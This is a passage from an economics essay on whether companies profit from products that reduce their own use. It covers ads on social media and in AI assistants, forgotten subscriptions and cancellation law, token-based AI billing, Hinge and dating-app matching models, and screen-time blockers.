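The finding that people put up with ads is solid. A nine-year experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed ads for a random 0.5% of all Facebook users, on phones as well as computers, and found a similarly weak response. The simulated subscription is less reliable because nobody in the Warwick experiment had to pay for Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated what people would pay by multiplying the sum each person demanded for giving up Facebook by 0.05, a ratio from earlier research. They therefore treated someone who wanted $100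 to go without Facebook for four weeks as willing to pay $5 to use it for that time. A higher ratio would make subscriptions look considerably more profitable.

The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they measure different things. The Warwick simulations measure what Facebook is worth to its users and leave out any money people waste on products that ads oversold. Acemoglu and colleagues consider that waste, and the higher prices that follow from it, the main harm. They too cite the nine-year experiment, and they take its finding that ads annoy people only a little as a sign that the larger harms come from something else. The papers also treat subscriptions differently. In the theoretical model, every user values the entertainment equally, so the right fee drives nobody away. Real Facebook users vary widely in how much they value the site, and a fee low enough for all of them would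 bring in little.

Neither comparison accounts for a platform redesigning itself to hold people longer. Acemoglu and colleagues fix the time people spend, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold the quality of the content constant, though they acknowledge that pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour toxic posts. Their results are therefore compatible with Ichihashi and Kim's, because people may mind the ads very little and still lose a great deal from what a company does to keep them watching.

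### Ads in AI answers

AI assistants look more like search engines than like video feeds, because people come to them with questions, some of which lead to a purchase. ChatGPT introduced ads in February 2026, and in most campaigns advertisers pay for clicks or other results, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). However, an assistant's answers cost more to produce than a page of search results, and the company usually also sells a subscription.

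Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, ask when such a company should put an ad in an answer to somebody who doesn't subscribe. An ad brings in money now. An answer without one makes the user more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe. The company should show the ad when

P × R ≥ β × (W_free − W_ad)

where P is the chance that the user reads an answer containing an ad, R is the revenue if she does, and β is the weight the company puts on the future. W_free and W_ad are what she can be expected to bring in later, after an answer without an ad and after one with an ad. Suppose P is 80% and R is 5 cents, so that the ad is worth 4 cents. If the right-hand side comes to 3 cents the company shows the ad, and if it comes to 6 cents it doesn't. Ads therefore go to people who don't mind them much and to questions that advertisers pay well for, such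 as where to stay in Lisbon.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Putting an ad in every answer earned more at first but left the company with fewer users and subscribers. In all eight market conditions they tried, a company that adjusted its policy to the user and the question did at least as well as one that always or never showed ads.

In this model, better rivals push the company towards answers without ads, because an annoyed user can ask a different assistant. The result relies on the plausible assumption that competition makes ad-free answers relatively more valuable in the long run. It seems to contradict Ichihashi and Kim, who find that rivals can make matters worse, but in their model a user can join several platforms and divide her time among them. If she could join only one, they note, competing platforms would drop addictive features altogether. Competition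 between AI assistants may therefore protect users better if people settle on one assistant than if they use several.

Ji and colleagues study a monopoly that offers an assistant in several plans and sets each plan's quality, advertising and price. They find that limiting advertising can leave consumers better off than either banning it or leaving it unlimited. In their example, the maximum amount of advertising makes a plan 90% less useful, because users trust the answers less and hold back personal details. Consumer surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 with advertising capped at 78% of the maximum.

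The cap on ads helps consumers largely by lowering the price of the ad-free plan. Without a cap, the cheap plans have so many ads that hardly anyone would switch down to them, so the company can charge premium subscribers more. A cap makes the cheap plans a more useful alternative, which forces the company to offer premium subscribers a better deal. A ban goes too far because ads pay for serving people who would bring in little through subscriptions. Without ad revenue, the company in the model offers nothing useful to the half of consumers who value the service least. The example depends on ads doing a great deal of damage. In other cases, a slight limit makes consumers worse off because some of them lose useful service that ads had paid for.

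Neither of these papers models a user whose need ends. In Zhang and colleagues' main model, each good answer makes users more likely to stay, and subscribers never leave. Leaving ads out of an answer is therefore a way to get more use later. Ji and colleagues' model covers a single period, so users have no time to learn or recover.

Zhang and colleagues' rule leads to a different decision if users can leave because the product has met their need. Suppose a student is about to ask her last algebra question, after which she will understand the subject and no longer need the assistant. She will bring in nothing later whether or not she sees an ad, so the right-hand side of the rule is zero and the company should show her one, however little it pays. The company would earn even more if the answer left her slightly confused and she had to come back, but how well to teach isn't one of the company's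 choices in the model.

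## Do subscriptions free a company from wanting more use?

A student who pays a flat $20 a month for an AI assistant costs the company money every time she asks about algebra. If an unclear answer makes her ask again, the company pays for the second answer too. Within each month, then, a flat subscription gives the company a reason to answer well and briefly. But the student decides every month whether to keep paying, and she may cancel if she rarely uses the assistant.

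### One month and many months

In any month, the company's profit from a subscriber is

profit = fee − (cost per message × number of messages)

Most of the cost per message is *inference cost*, the computing cost of producing the model's answers. The $20 fee matches the price of ChatGPT's Plus plan given in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026). Suppose each message costs 4 cents, and a light user sends 20 messages a month, a medium user 200 and a heavy user 600. The company makes $19.20 on the light user and $12 on the medium user, and loses $4 on the heavy user.

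Renewals change the ranking. Suppose that 15% of light users, 4% of medium users and 2% of heavy users cancel each month. The customer-value formula gives a subscriber's worth as the monthly profit divided by the sum of the discount rate (still 1% a month) and the monthly chance of cancelling.

| Subscriber | Monthly profit | Value at 4 cents a message | Value at 0.4 cents a message |
|---|---|---|---|
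| Light | $19.20 | $120 | $125 |
| Medium | $12.00 | $240 | $384 |
| Heavy | −$4.00 | −$133 | $587 |

At 4 cents, the medium user is worth twice as much to the company as the light user, and the company loses more money the longer the heavy user stays subscribed. The company would like its heaviest users to use the product less and its lightest users to use it more.

If the medium user learns to write her own essays and drops to 20 messages a month, the monthly profit on her rises by $7.20. But if she also becomes as likely to cancel as other light users, the total profit the company can expect from her halves. The company gains from the change only if her chance of cancelling stays below 7% a month.

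A flat fee gives the company a reason to discourage heavy use only while that use is expensive to serve. If computing gets cheaper and a message costs 0.4 cents, as in the last column, even the heavy user leaves the company $17.60 a month. The company then has little reason to restrain anybody and good reason to build habits that make people renew.

### Subscribers who forget to cancel

Some people forget they have a subscription and keep paying for a service they don't use. If such a subscriber has a 5% chance of cancelling each month, she is worth $333 to the company, more than any of the other subscribers when each message costs it 4 cents. She is easy to confuse with the light user because both cost almost nothing to serve, but the light user may be getting exactly what she wants from 20 messages, while the subscriber who forgot gets nothing.

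Gyms have long had members like this. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs that recorded every visit. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass cost $100. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. After they stopped going, they waited an average of 2.31 full months to cancel, which cost them $187, though cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. One in five waited at least four months.

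DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are overconfident and expect to exercise more, and cancel sooner, than they do. They surveyed 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall, who expected to go 9.5 times the following month. The clubs' members, who were different people, went 4.17 times a month. Some members may have deliberately bought a flat-fee membership to push themselves to go. This could explain why they paid so much per visit, but not why they kept paying after their last visit. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

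In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a payment card network to estimate how much such payments are worth to ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspaper companies. When a bank replaces an expired or stolen card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about two percentage points in a normal month, but by eight points a month around a card replacement. Purchases of petrol and groceries on the account soon returned to normal, so people had not simply moved their spending to another card.

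Einav and colleagues then fitted a model in which a subscriber's interest in a service changes over time, but she considers cancelling only in months when she happens to think about the subscription. The chance that she would think about it in a given month averaged 18%. Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87%, with a range of 14% to 230%, compared with what they would have earned if every subscriber had paid attention every month. At the service with the largest effect, subscribers stayed for 14.2 months, while attentive ones would have left after 3.9. The effect was also larger among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

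These estimates assume that prices and sign-ups stay constant, so the true gain is probably smaller. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel. The card records also can't show who was still using a service.

Income from subscribers who forget to cancel is awkward for a product that aims to reduce its own usage, because the customers it succeeds with are the ones who stop opening it. Suppose a treatment app that charges $20 a month cures a patient, who then has an 18% chance each month of noticing the charge and canceling. On average, she will pay for four or five more months, or about $90. This money counts as a gain from success in the customer-value formula and could make a cure more profitable than it looks, but the patient would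 want it back.

A company can give up this income voluntarily. In May 2020 Netflix began asking inactive members whether they wanted to stay, and cancelled the accounts of those who didn't reply. It asked people who had watched nothing in the year since they joined, or nothing for more than two years. Netflix said these accounts made up less than half of one percent of its membership, a few hundred thousand people, so the policy cost it little. Because Netflix waited two years to ask former viewers, one on the $12.99-a-month standard plan could pay more than $300 in that time.

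### Rules on cancelling

American law does more about subscriptions that are hard to cancel than about those people forget. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that required cancelling to be at least as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis, according to the FTC's March 2026 notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*, which also asked for comments on a possible replacement. By September the FTC had announced neither a new rule nor a timetable (Dreyer and Slawe, *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026).

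A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, still requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a recurring charge, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charge. About 30 states have their own laws on renewals or cancellation. On October 1, 2026, New York City added the first municipal rule, which requires cancelling to be as simple as enrolling. Fines run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third, and the city can also seek refunds of everything a company charged after a customer first tried to cancel.

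Amazon received the largest penalty so far, after the FTC accused it of enrolling people in its Prime membership without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In internal documents included in the FTC's case, employees called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" (Fortune, 2025). Amazon had argued that its sign-up and cancellation processes were clear to most customers. In September 2025, the FTC announced that Amazon had agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The total is a little under 6% of Amazon's subscription revenue, which Fortune puts at more than $44 billion.

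The FTC has also pursued smaller companies. In July 2026 it filed a complaint against Genesis Tech, a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that turns into $45 a month and a cancel button that leads nowhere. In October the agency began sending $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash-advance app it had accused of obstructing cancellations, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026). According to Levine's *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups* (2026), the FTC and 21 states allege that cancelling the Uber One membership could take up to 23 screens, which Uber denies. The case should go to trial in 2027.

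An easy cancel button helps only people who remember that they are paying. Inattention and the effort of cancelling explain the card data about equally well. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial. New York City requires reminders before renewal only for subscriptions with an initial paid term of at least a year, so an ordinary monthly plan can renew without one. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring subscribers to choose again every six months whether to stay would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention.

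### Charging by the token

Metered billing removes the profit from forgotten subscriptions, because a customer who uses nothing pays nothing. Sellers of AI models usually charge software companies by the *token*, a chunk of text such as a short word or part of a longer one.

A seller that charges by the token earns more when answers are long or when customers have to ask again. Suppose a software company sends a model a million questions a month and pays $10 per million tokens of output. If the model settles each question in one answer of 400 tokens, the bill is $4,000. If it takes three answers of 700 tokens each, the bill is $21,000. On a flat fee, the seller would bear the cost of the extra text.

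Customers also have trouble checking the token count. Many models produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and sellers often charge for this text without showing it in full. Even when the text is visible, customers can't be sure of the count, because a model can build the same word from one token or several. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) showed that a seller could report more tokens than the model used without raising suspicion. They did not show that any company does this. They found that charging by the character would remove the incentive to overcharge in this way, since the number of characters is the same however the seller divides the text.

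*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an outside auditor for hidden reasoning. The auditor checks digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens and tests whether the text is relevant to the question. In experiments, this method detected inflated token counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. Neither remedy addresses a model that actually writes 700 tokens when 400 would be enough, because the bill for those tokens is accurate.

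AI companies have been combining flat fees with limits and metering, mainly because of heavy users. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it much more than expected. That June the coding tool Cursor replaced the monthly allowance of 500 requests on its $20 plan with one based on what the models cost to run. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. In August Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them.

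A usage limit's effect on the company's incentives depends on what happens when a subscriber reaches it. If the heavy user in the first example has to stop at 300 messages, the company makes $8 a month on her instead of losing $4, and it still gains if she needs fewer. If it sells her the other 300 messages at 6 cents each, it makes $14, and every further message adds 2 cents. The two plans look much the same to most subscribers, but under the second the company no longer has a reason to help its heaviest users cut down.

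A careful buyer can restrain a metered seller. The software company with a million questions might find another model that charges $20 per million tokens but settles each question in 400 tokens. The rate is double, but the monthly bill is $8,000 instead of $21,000. To find this out, the buyer has to test both models on its own questions and count how many each one settles. It also has to be able to switch and have a reason to care about the bill. A company that charges its own customers a flat fee has that reason, but one that passes on its token costs with a markup profits from long answers, as the seller does.

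A buyer that closely tracks its token use controls the cost of answers, but this may not help the person asking. For example, a tutoring company that pays by the token and charges pupils a flat fee saves money when the model gives them solutions instead of coaching them.

### Plans for people who need less

The length of a plan can matter more than its price. Suppose the medium user needs help for up to three months, at a computing cost of $8 a month. On the monthly plan, the company makes $12 if she learns what she needs in one month and $36 if she takes three. If she buys a three-month pass for $60, the company still makes $36 if she takes three months, but $52 if she takes one. The pass reverses the incentive, but the company earns just as much if she gives up, as it would with an up-front payment for a course of treatment.

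The pass has to expire unless the customer renews it. At the gyms, the annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after 12 months, and the clubs sent members a card beforehand to encourage them to renew. Monthly members could leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after the first year. Among annual members, average attendance was 27% higher in the second year than in the first, because infrequent visitors had let their contracts lapse. Monthly contracts kept infrequent visitors enrolled, and average attendance among monthly members fell over time.

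Paying per visit suits people who use a product occasionally, but many customers don't see themselves as occasional users. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people in the mall to assume they would go to the gym five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 membership. A company that showed new customers how often people like them use the product would probably sell more passes. It would also give up income, since 4.3 visits a month at $10 each bring in $43 rather than $70.

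Cheaper plans raise the same problem. In four experiments with 1,063 participants, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found that offering a single ad-supported version of an AI assistant tempted paying subscribers to downgrade, while offering two made them more likely to keep their current plan. They had predicted this, reasoning that comparing more options takes more effort, so subscribers fall back on the plan they know. Offering two versions is useful to a company protecting its revenue, but it doesn't help a subscriber who would be better off with a cheaper plan.

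The gyms let members suspend their contracts for three months a year, which would seem ideal for needs that come and go. Monthly members paid nothing in that time, but few people used the option. Pausing takes the same attention as cancelling, so somebody who forgets to do one will probably forget the other. An automatic pause after a month without use would solve this. The company would lose the income from forgotten accounts, but it would keep the customer's details and make it easy for her to come back. In Einav and colleagues' data, which covered about two years, only about a fifth of the people who dropped a service returned in that time. There may therefore be many former customers to win back, though the study didn't test a pause.

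The Amazon settlement requires the company to refund some Prime customers who made little use of the service. To qualify, customers must have signed up through one of the disputed screens or tried and failed to cancel online. They must also have used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after enrolling. The FTC says that Amazon had refunded over $845 million by September 2026 and that the maximum refund is now $200 per customer.

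A company could choose to offer such refunds, but if a single visit canceled the refund, the company could keep $20 by sending a notification that got a former user to open the app once. A higher threshold would make this harder but would give the company a reason to push light users to reach it. The three-month pass avoids both problems because the company already has the money and no visit can add to it.

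## Do dating apps show that a company can profit from being deleted?

Hinge, a dating app, has advertised itself as "designed to be deleted" since 2019. It is free to join and makes most of its money from monthly subscriptions, so it loses two paying customers when subscribers fall in love and cancel. Its revenue has still grown every year since. Hinge's owner, Match Group, also owns Tinder, which has a more casual reputation and is shrinking.

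### Hinge's growth and Tinder's decline

Hinge's revenue rose from $197 million in 2021 to $550 million in 2024. Match's quarterly reports show how much of the growth came from more paying users and how much from higher spending. The table compares third quarters.

| Third quarter | Hinge revenue ($ million) | Hinge paying users (million) | Hinge monthly revenue per paying user | Tinder revenue ($ million) | Tinder paying users (million) |
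|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 107 | 1.3 | $27 | 509 | 10.4 |
| 2024 | 145 | 1.6 | $30 | 503 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 185 | 1.9 | $33 | 491 | 9.3 |

Hinge's paying users grew by more than 40% in two years, and spending per paying user rose by about a fifth. Tinder lost more than a million paying users over the same period.

Match Group (2026) reported that Hinge's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 22% higher than a year earlier, which puts it at roughly $205 million. Hinge's monthly users, most of whom pay nothing, rose by 13%. The company still expects Hinge to reach $1 billion in revenue in 2027. In the same quarter, Tinder's revenue fell 1% to about $457 million and its paying users fell 5% to 8.5 million (Umoh, *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, 2026). Hinge therefore has less than half of Tinder's revenue, though Match's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, expects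 it to be the larger of the two in the long run (Traderzeitung, *Match Group*, 2026).

Hinge has grown in a weak market. Match as a whole had 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, and its revenue fell 2.5% to $891.2 million, according to StockStory's *Match Group's (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). It had 16.5 million paying users in 2022. Bumble, a rival, went private for $1.3 billion, a fraction of its value when it first sold shares to the public (SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026)).

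None of these figures shows how long people stay. Hinge averaged about 1.75 million paying users in the year to September 2025 and ended it with nearly 300,000 more than it started with. Its quarterly reports would look the same whether it had found over seven million new subscribers who typically stayed for three months or about two million who typically stayed for a year.

Some of the growth also comes from new countries. Hinge entered six in Europe and four in Latin America in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue in the European markets it is expanding into rose 86% in a year. A new country has a backlog of single people who have never tried the app, much as Gilead had a backlog of patients. Sales can rise quickly there whether users find partners in a month or in two years.

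### What Hinge asks after a date

Most dating apps don't know what happens after two users arrange to meet. In 2018 Hinge introduced a short survey called "We Met" to find out. Some days after two users exchange phone numbers in the app, Hinge asks each of them privately whether they met, and whether the other was the type of person they would like to see again. Hinge says it uses the answers to improve its recommendations.

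The survey is a better test of the slogan than any count of visits, but it doesn't cover what happens after the date. A couple who enjoy an evening together and part a month later look like a success. If a couple marry without answering the survey, Hinge sees only that two accounts have closed. Hinge also doesn't disclose the details of its recommendations, so outsiders can't tell how much the answers influence whom it shows.

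Hinge's Standouts feature fits the slogan less well. It is a separate feed of some of the profiles a user is most likely to find attractive, and she can contact the people in it only by sending a "Rose". She gets one free Rose a week and can buy more. This may protect popular people from getting too many messages, and it may help those who pay to meet somebody sooner. But it also means that Hinge picks out people she would probably like and charges her to approach more than one of them a week.

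Tinder's equivalent of the survey measures only activity inside the app. Umoh writes that after Rascoff took over, he asked employees what success looked like, and many named quarterly profit targets. He replaced these with "sparks", conversations that reach at least six exchanges in each direction. Tinder had found that such conversations were more likely to lead to plans to meet. But a user who chats for years without finding a partner would still produce many sparks.

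### Why a matchmaker might gain from delay

Economists have modelled the suspicion that dating apps hold back good matches. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) describes a monopoly app that collects a fee, or shows ads, in every period that a user spends searching. The model assumes that everyone agrees on who is more desirable and that the app knows each user's rank. The app recommends one person to each user per period, and the two leave together if both accept. New users arrive at a constant rate. A match is worth the product of the two people's ranks, so society does best when the app pairs people of equal rank.

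An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose half the users have rank 30 and half have rank 10. A match between two 30s is then worth $900 to each, a mixed match $300, and a match between two 10s $100. The app can't charge more than $10 a month. If it immediately matches users of equal rank, everybody leaves after a month and it earns $10 from each.

Now suppose the app sends each user someone of the other rank nine times out of ten. The 30s turn the 10s down, because waiting for another 30 is worth far more. Everyone searches for ten months and pays $100, on average. The 10s are only just willing to join at that cost, and the app earns ten times as much.

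To do this, the app has to be able to tell its users apart. If it knew nothing about them and recommended people at random, half of the recommendations would be suitable, and the average search would last two months. Better data could therefore make matching worse. Gieselmann proves more generally that random matching is almost never the most profitable rule, and that pairing equals isn't either if the app relies on ads or can't charge high fees.

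The result fails if the app can set a high personal price for each user. It could charge the 30s $900 and the 10s $100, introduce everybody to a suitable partner immediately, and keep the entire value of the matches. Gieselmann suggests that apps don't do this because they may be unable to charge so much and because many users would rather see ads than pay. Some users also overestimate their own appeal and expect a short search, so a monthly fee looks cheap to them and they end up paying more than they planned.

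The model shows that delay can be profitable, but it doesn't show that any app practises it. Real users disagree about who is attractive, so matches can please both sides without any ranking. Gieselmann notes that Hinge claims to use the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. An app that followed it faithfully would be trying to make good matches.

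### Faster dates and better partners

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) uses a model without the ranking. People's tastes lie on a circle, and two people suit each other better the closer together they are. The app can improve by introducing people faster or by getting better at screening out those who are too far apart. Couples leave the app when they meet, then gradually learn how well they fit. Either partner can end the relationship and pay a fee to return to the app.

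The app profits from faster introductions, because they make returning more attractive, but loses money from better screening, because more couples stay together. Both improvements benefit users and, under mild assumptions, lower the fee. A profit-seeking app would therefore become very good at arranging first dates and neglect whether the couples stay together.

This conclusion relies heavily on the model's assumption that new users join free, which means all of the app's income comes from people whose relationships have ended. Hinge also lets people join free, but it can sell a subscription to somebody who has never had a date through the app. If newcomers paid, a reputation for lasting relationships could bring in money that the model leaves out.

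The distinction is still useful for reading Hinge's survey. Asking whether two people met mostly measures how well the app arranges dates, while asking whether they want to meet again gives information about fit. Antler and colleagues predict that an app has no incentive to improve fit. Hinge's decision to collect this information is modest evidence that the company sees some benefit in good matches, though collecting answers takes little effort and doesn't commit the company to anything.

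### Paying for the search or for a partner

*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares subscriptions with contracts. Under a contract, the user pays once and the app keeps introducing people until she finds a partner or the app runs out of candidates. The paper assumes that a match is worth less to her the longer she waits for it. With a subscription, she keeps paying only while the fee is below the current value of a match multiplied by her chance of finding one.

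Suppose a match is worth $1,000 to every user at the start and loses 10% of its value each month. Users have about a 10% chance of finding a match each month, and the app costs nothing to run. Under Cui and Hamilton's formulas, the best subscription price is about $50 a month. Users who haven't met anybody give up after about six and a half months, just under half of users find a partner, and the company earns an average of $241 per user. If the company instead offered a contract paid upfront, it could charge each user $487. Everybody would eventually find a partner, because users who had already paid would have no reason to stop looking.

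Cui and Hamilton prove that a subscription earns at least 36.7% of what a contract would under all market conditions in their model. They suggest this helps explain why subscriptions, which are far easier to sell, are so common. When running costs are low, as they are online, contracts earn more, and they also match more people if matching is slow enough.

The same formulas give some support to Hinge. If the chance of a match doubles, the best subscription price rises to about $114 a month, and the company earns $374 per user instead of $241, even though people leave sooner. A subscription app can profit from matching people faster if users know that it does and will pay for it. This could explain why Hinge earns nearly twice as much per paying user as Tinder, but Hinge's users may also just be older or richer.

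The conflict returns when the app can predict whom each user will like. Cui and Hamilton find that the app then does best under a subscription by showing each user the worst candidates, and under a contract by matching each user as quickly as possible. Users can't tell whom the app has held back, even though they can see what it charges.

A company that is paid up front under a contract has less reason to deliver. An app that charges only after a couple forms has to find out that they did, and the couple could delete the app without telling it. Selective Search, an expensive matchmaking service that Cui and Hamilton describe, partly addresses the problem with up-front payment by promising a fixed number of introductions within a fixed period.

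### What could make delay unprofitable

A dating app can survive while its customers keep leaving because, as defenders of the apps often point out, there will always be more single people. But that doesn't give the company a reason to match people quickly. In Gieselmann's model, delaying matches is profitable even with a constant supply of new users.

Frustration is a stronger check on delaying matches. In the example with ranks of 30 and 10, suppose a fifth of those still searching give up after each month without a partner. The app that stretches out the search now earns only $36 per user instead of $100, and only 36% of its users find a partner. An app that matched everybody in the first month would still earn $10 per user. The slow app earns $26 more per user but produces far fewer couples. If each person who found a partner were worth more than $40 to the company in other ways, the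 fast app would earn more.

Word of mouth is the most likely source of that $40. Gieselmann cites research that online dating has become the most common way to meet a partner, so many satisfied customers can recommend it. Hinge hasn't published how many extra sign-ups its couples bring in.

Frustrated customers also talk about their experiences. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) describes a 27-year-old in Chicago whose Hinge date was shorter than he had claimed and had no job. It reports that apps including Hinge and Grindr are trying to win people back with AI matchmakers, real-life events and premium subscriptions. Better matchmaking could shorten a user's search, but a more expensive subscription makes each extra month of searching more profitable for the company.

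Competition could also force dating apps to act in their users' interests. Cui and Hamilton describe earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that this can happen if matchmakers have perfect information about how well people suit each other. But competition in the American market is limited. Match held an estimated 60% of the market in 2020, and a user who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still Match's customer. Hinge's success may have drawn some subscribers away from Tinder, but Match would rather lose them to Hinge than to a rival such as Bumble.

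### The lawsuit and Tinder's experiments

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users filed a proposed class action against Match in federal court in California (*Oksayan v. MatchGroup*). They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and another Match app, The League, used addictive, game-like features to keep people paying, and that this made Hinge's slogan misleading. Match called the suit ridiculous. It said its business did not depend on advertising or engagement figures and it tried to get people on dates and off its apps.

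Match is right about advertising, which brings in very little of its revenue, but a subscription company can also gain when users take longer to find a partner. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration under the apps' terms of use without ruling on the merits, so the case produced no evidence like the internal emails that came out at Google's antitrust trial.

Match's statements to investors are more informative. Match Group (2025) set aside about $50 million for marketing, expansion and tests of features that put users first. The company warned that tests at Tinder would reduce revenue by about $14 million in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 3% of the app's quarterly revenue. In 2026 it continued to tell investors that it would accept lower revenue at Tinder in return for better results for users.

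Umoh reports that by October 2026 Tinder matches were up 14% from a year earlier and more users were reaching the six-exchange threshold, but revenue had not risen. Match could afford to wait because it had cut costs by more than its sales fell, which raised its second-quarter net income 36%, to $171 million.

These statements are good evidence that improving a dating app can cost money in the short run, since a company has no obvious reason to invent such a loss. They don't show that Tinder lost the money because people found partners sooner. Some of the loss may have come from giving away features that people used to buy. Match is also accepting the loss in order to grow again. Rascoff counts rising retention among the successes so far, and he wants to bring back single people who have left.

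### What Hinge proves

Hinge shows that a company can advertise its own deletion and still multiply its revenue. The promise may even attract customers, because people who are tired of swiping will pay more for an app they expect to leave. But people respond to the promise when they sign up, long before they know whether Hinge kept it, so the growth doesn't show whether the app finds partners as fast as it can or is only somewhat better than Tinder and slower than it could be.

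To tell these apart, Hinge would have to follow everyone who joined in a given month and report how many had left in a relationship, given up or kept searching after three, six and twelve months, and how much each group had paid. It would have to ask again a year later, because some couples separate and return to the app. Figures from countries where Hinge has operated for many years would matter most, because fewer users there are new to it. If the time to a lasting relationship fell in those countries while revenue rose, the slogan would accurately describe Hinge's business.

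Even that could reflect a change in who joins. The best evidence would come from Hinge's own experiments, in which it shows different recommendations to randomly chosen groups of users. In some of these, one version will have produced more couples and the other more revenue, and Hinge knows which version it kept.

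## Will people pay for apps that help them cut down?

People buy screen-time blockers and drinking apps even though, unlike Hinge, which sells something people want more of, these apps offer less of something their customers enjoy. Blockers sell despite also competing with the free time limits that Apple and Google build into their phones.

A product that helps people cut down on a habit does not necessarily reduce its own use. A blocker may have to stay on the phone for years to limit the use of other apps, whereas a stop-smoking programme becomes unnecessary if it works. A company can therefore do a great deal to reduce its customers' scrolling or drinking while trying just as hard to keep them subscribed.

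### What a time limit is worth

A *commitment device* is a restriction that people place on themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted, as when a gambler asks a casino to turn him away. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested one on about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time for about three months in 2020. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for each app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit could get more time only after a delay, or not at all.

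Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their usual use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the limits cut time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the 1.4% cut in teenagers' use from TikTok's prompt. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. People with limits reported less compulsive use, but their overall well-being did not clearly improve.

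After three weeks, participants chose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and various sums of money. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10.

At that rate, a year of limits is worth about $73. Opal, a popular blocker, charges $99.99 a year, or $5.77 for three weeks, so between 20% and 58% of the participants valued the limits at more than Opal's price. Far fewer would probably buy a subscription. The participants had already set up their limits with the help of a survey, and giving up money from researchers is easier than spending their own.

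Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved because, in their model, using an app today makes it more tempting tomorrow. They tested this by paying some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut back. Those participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Most of the reduction faded quickly, so many people would need a blocker for longer than a few weeks.

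The problem also varies widely from person to person. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, and short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the exact shares may not hold today.

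### Why people buy too little restraint

People decide whether to buy a commitment device based on how big they think their problem is. Participants without limits underestimated how much they would use the six apps by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. A blocker is valuable only for the time people wish they hadn't spent, and 6 minutes is a large part of that time.

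Suppose a man spends an hour a day more on his phone than he would choose in advance. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the first excess minute costs him almost nothing and each further minute costs him more. If the cost rises to $2 an hour by the last minute, it averages $1 an hour, or $365 a year. Suppose he also thinks the temptation is half as strong as it is. He then expects half an hour of excess use a day at an average cost of 50 cents an hour, or $91 a year, so he turns down a $99.99 subscription that would have been worth $365 to him.

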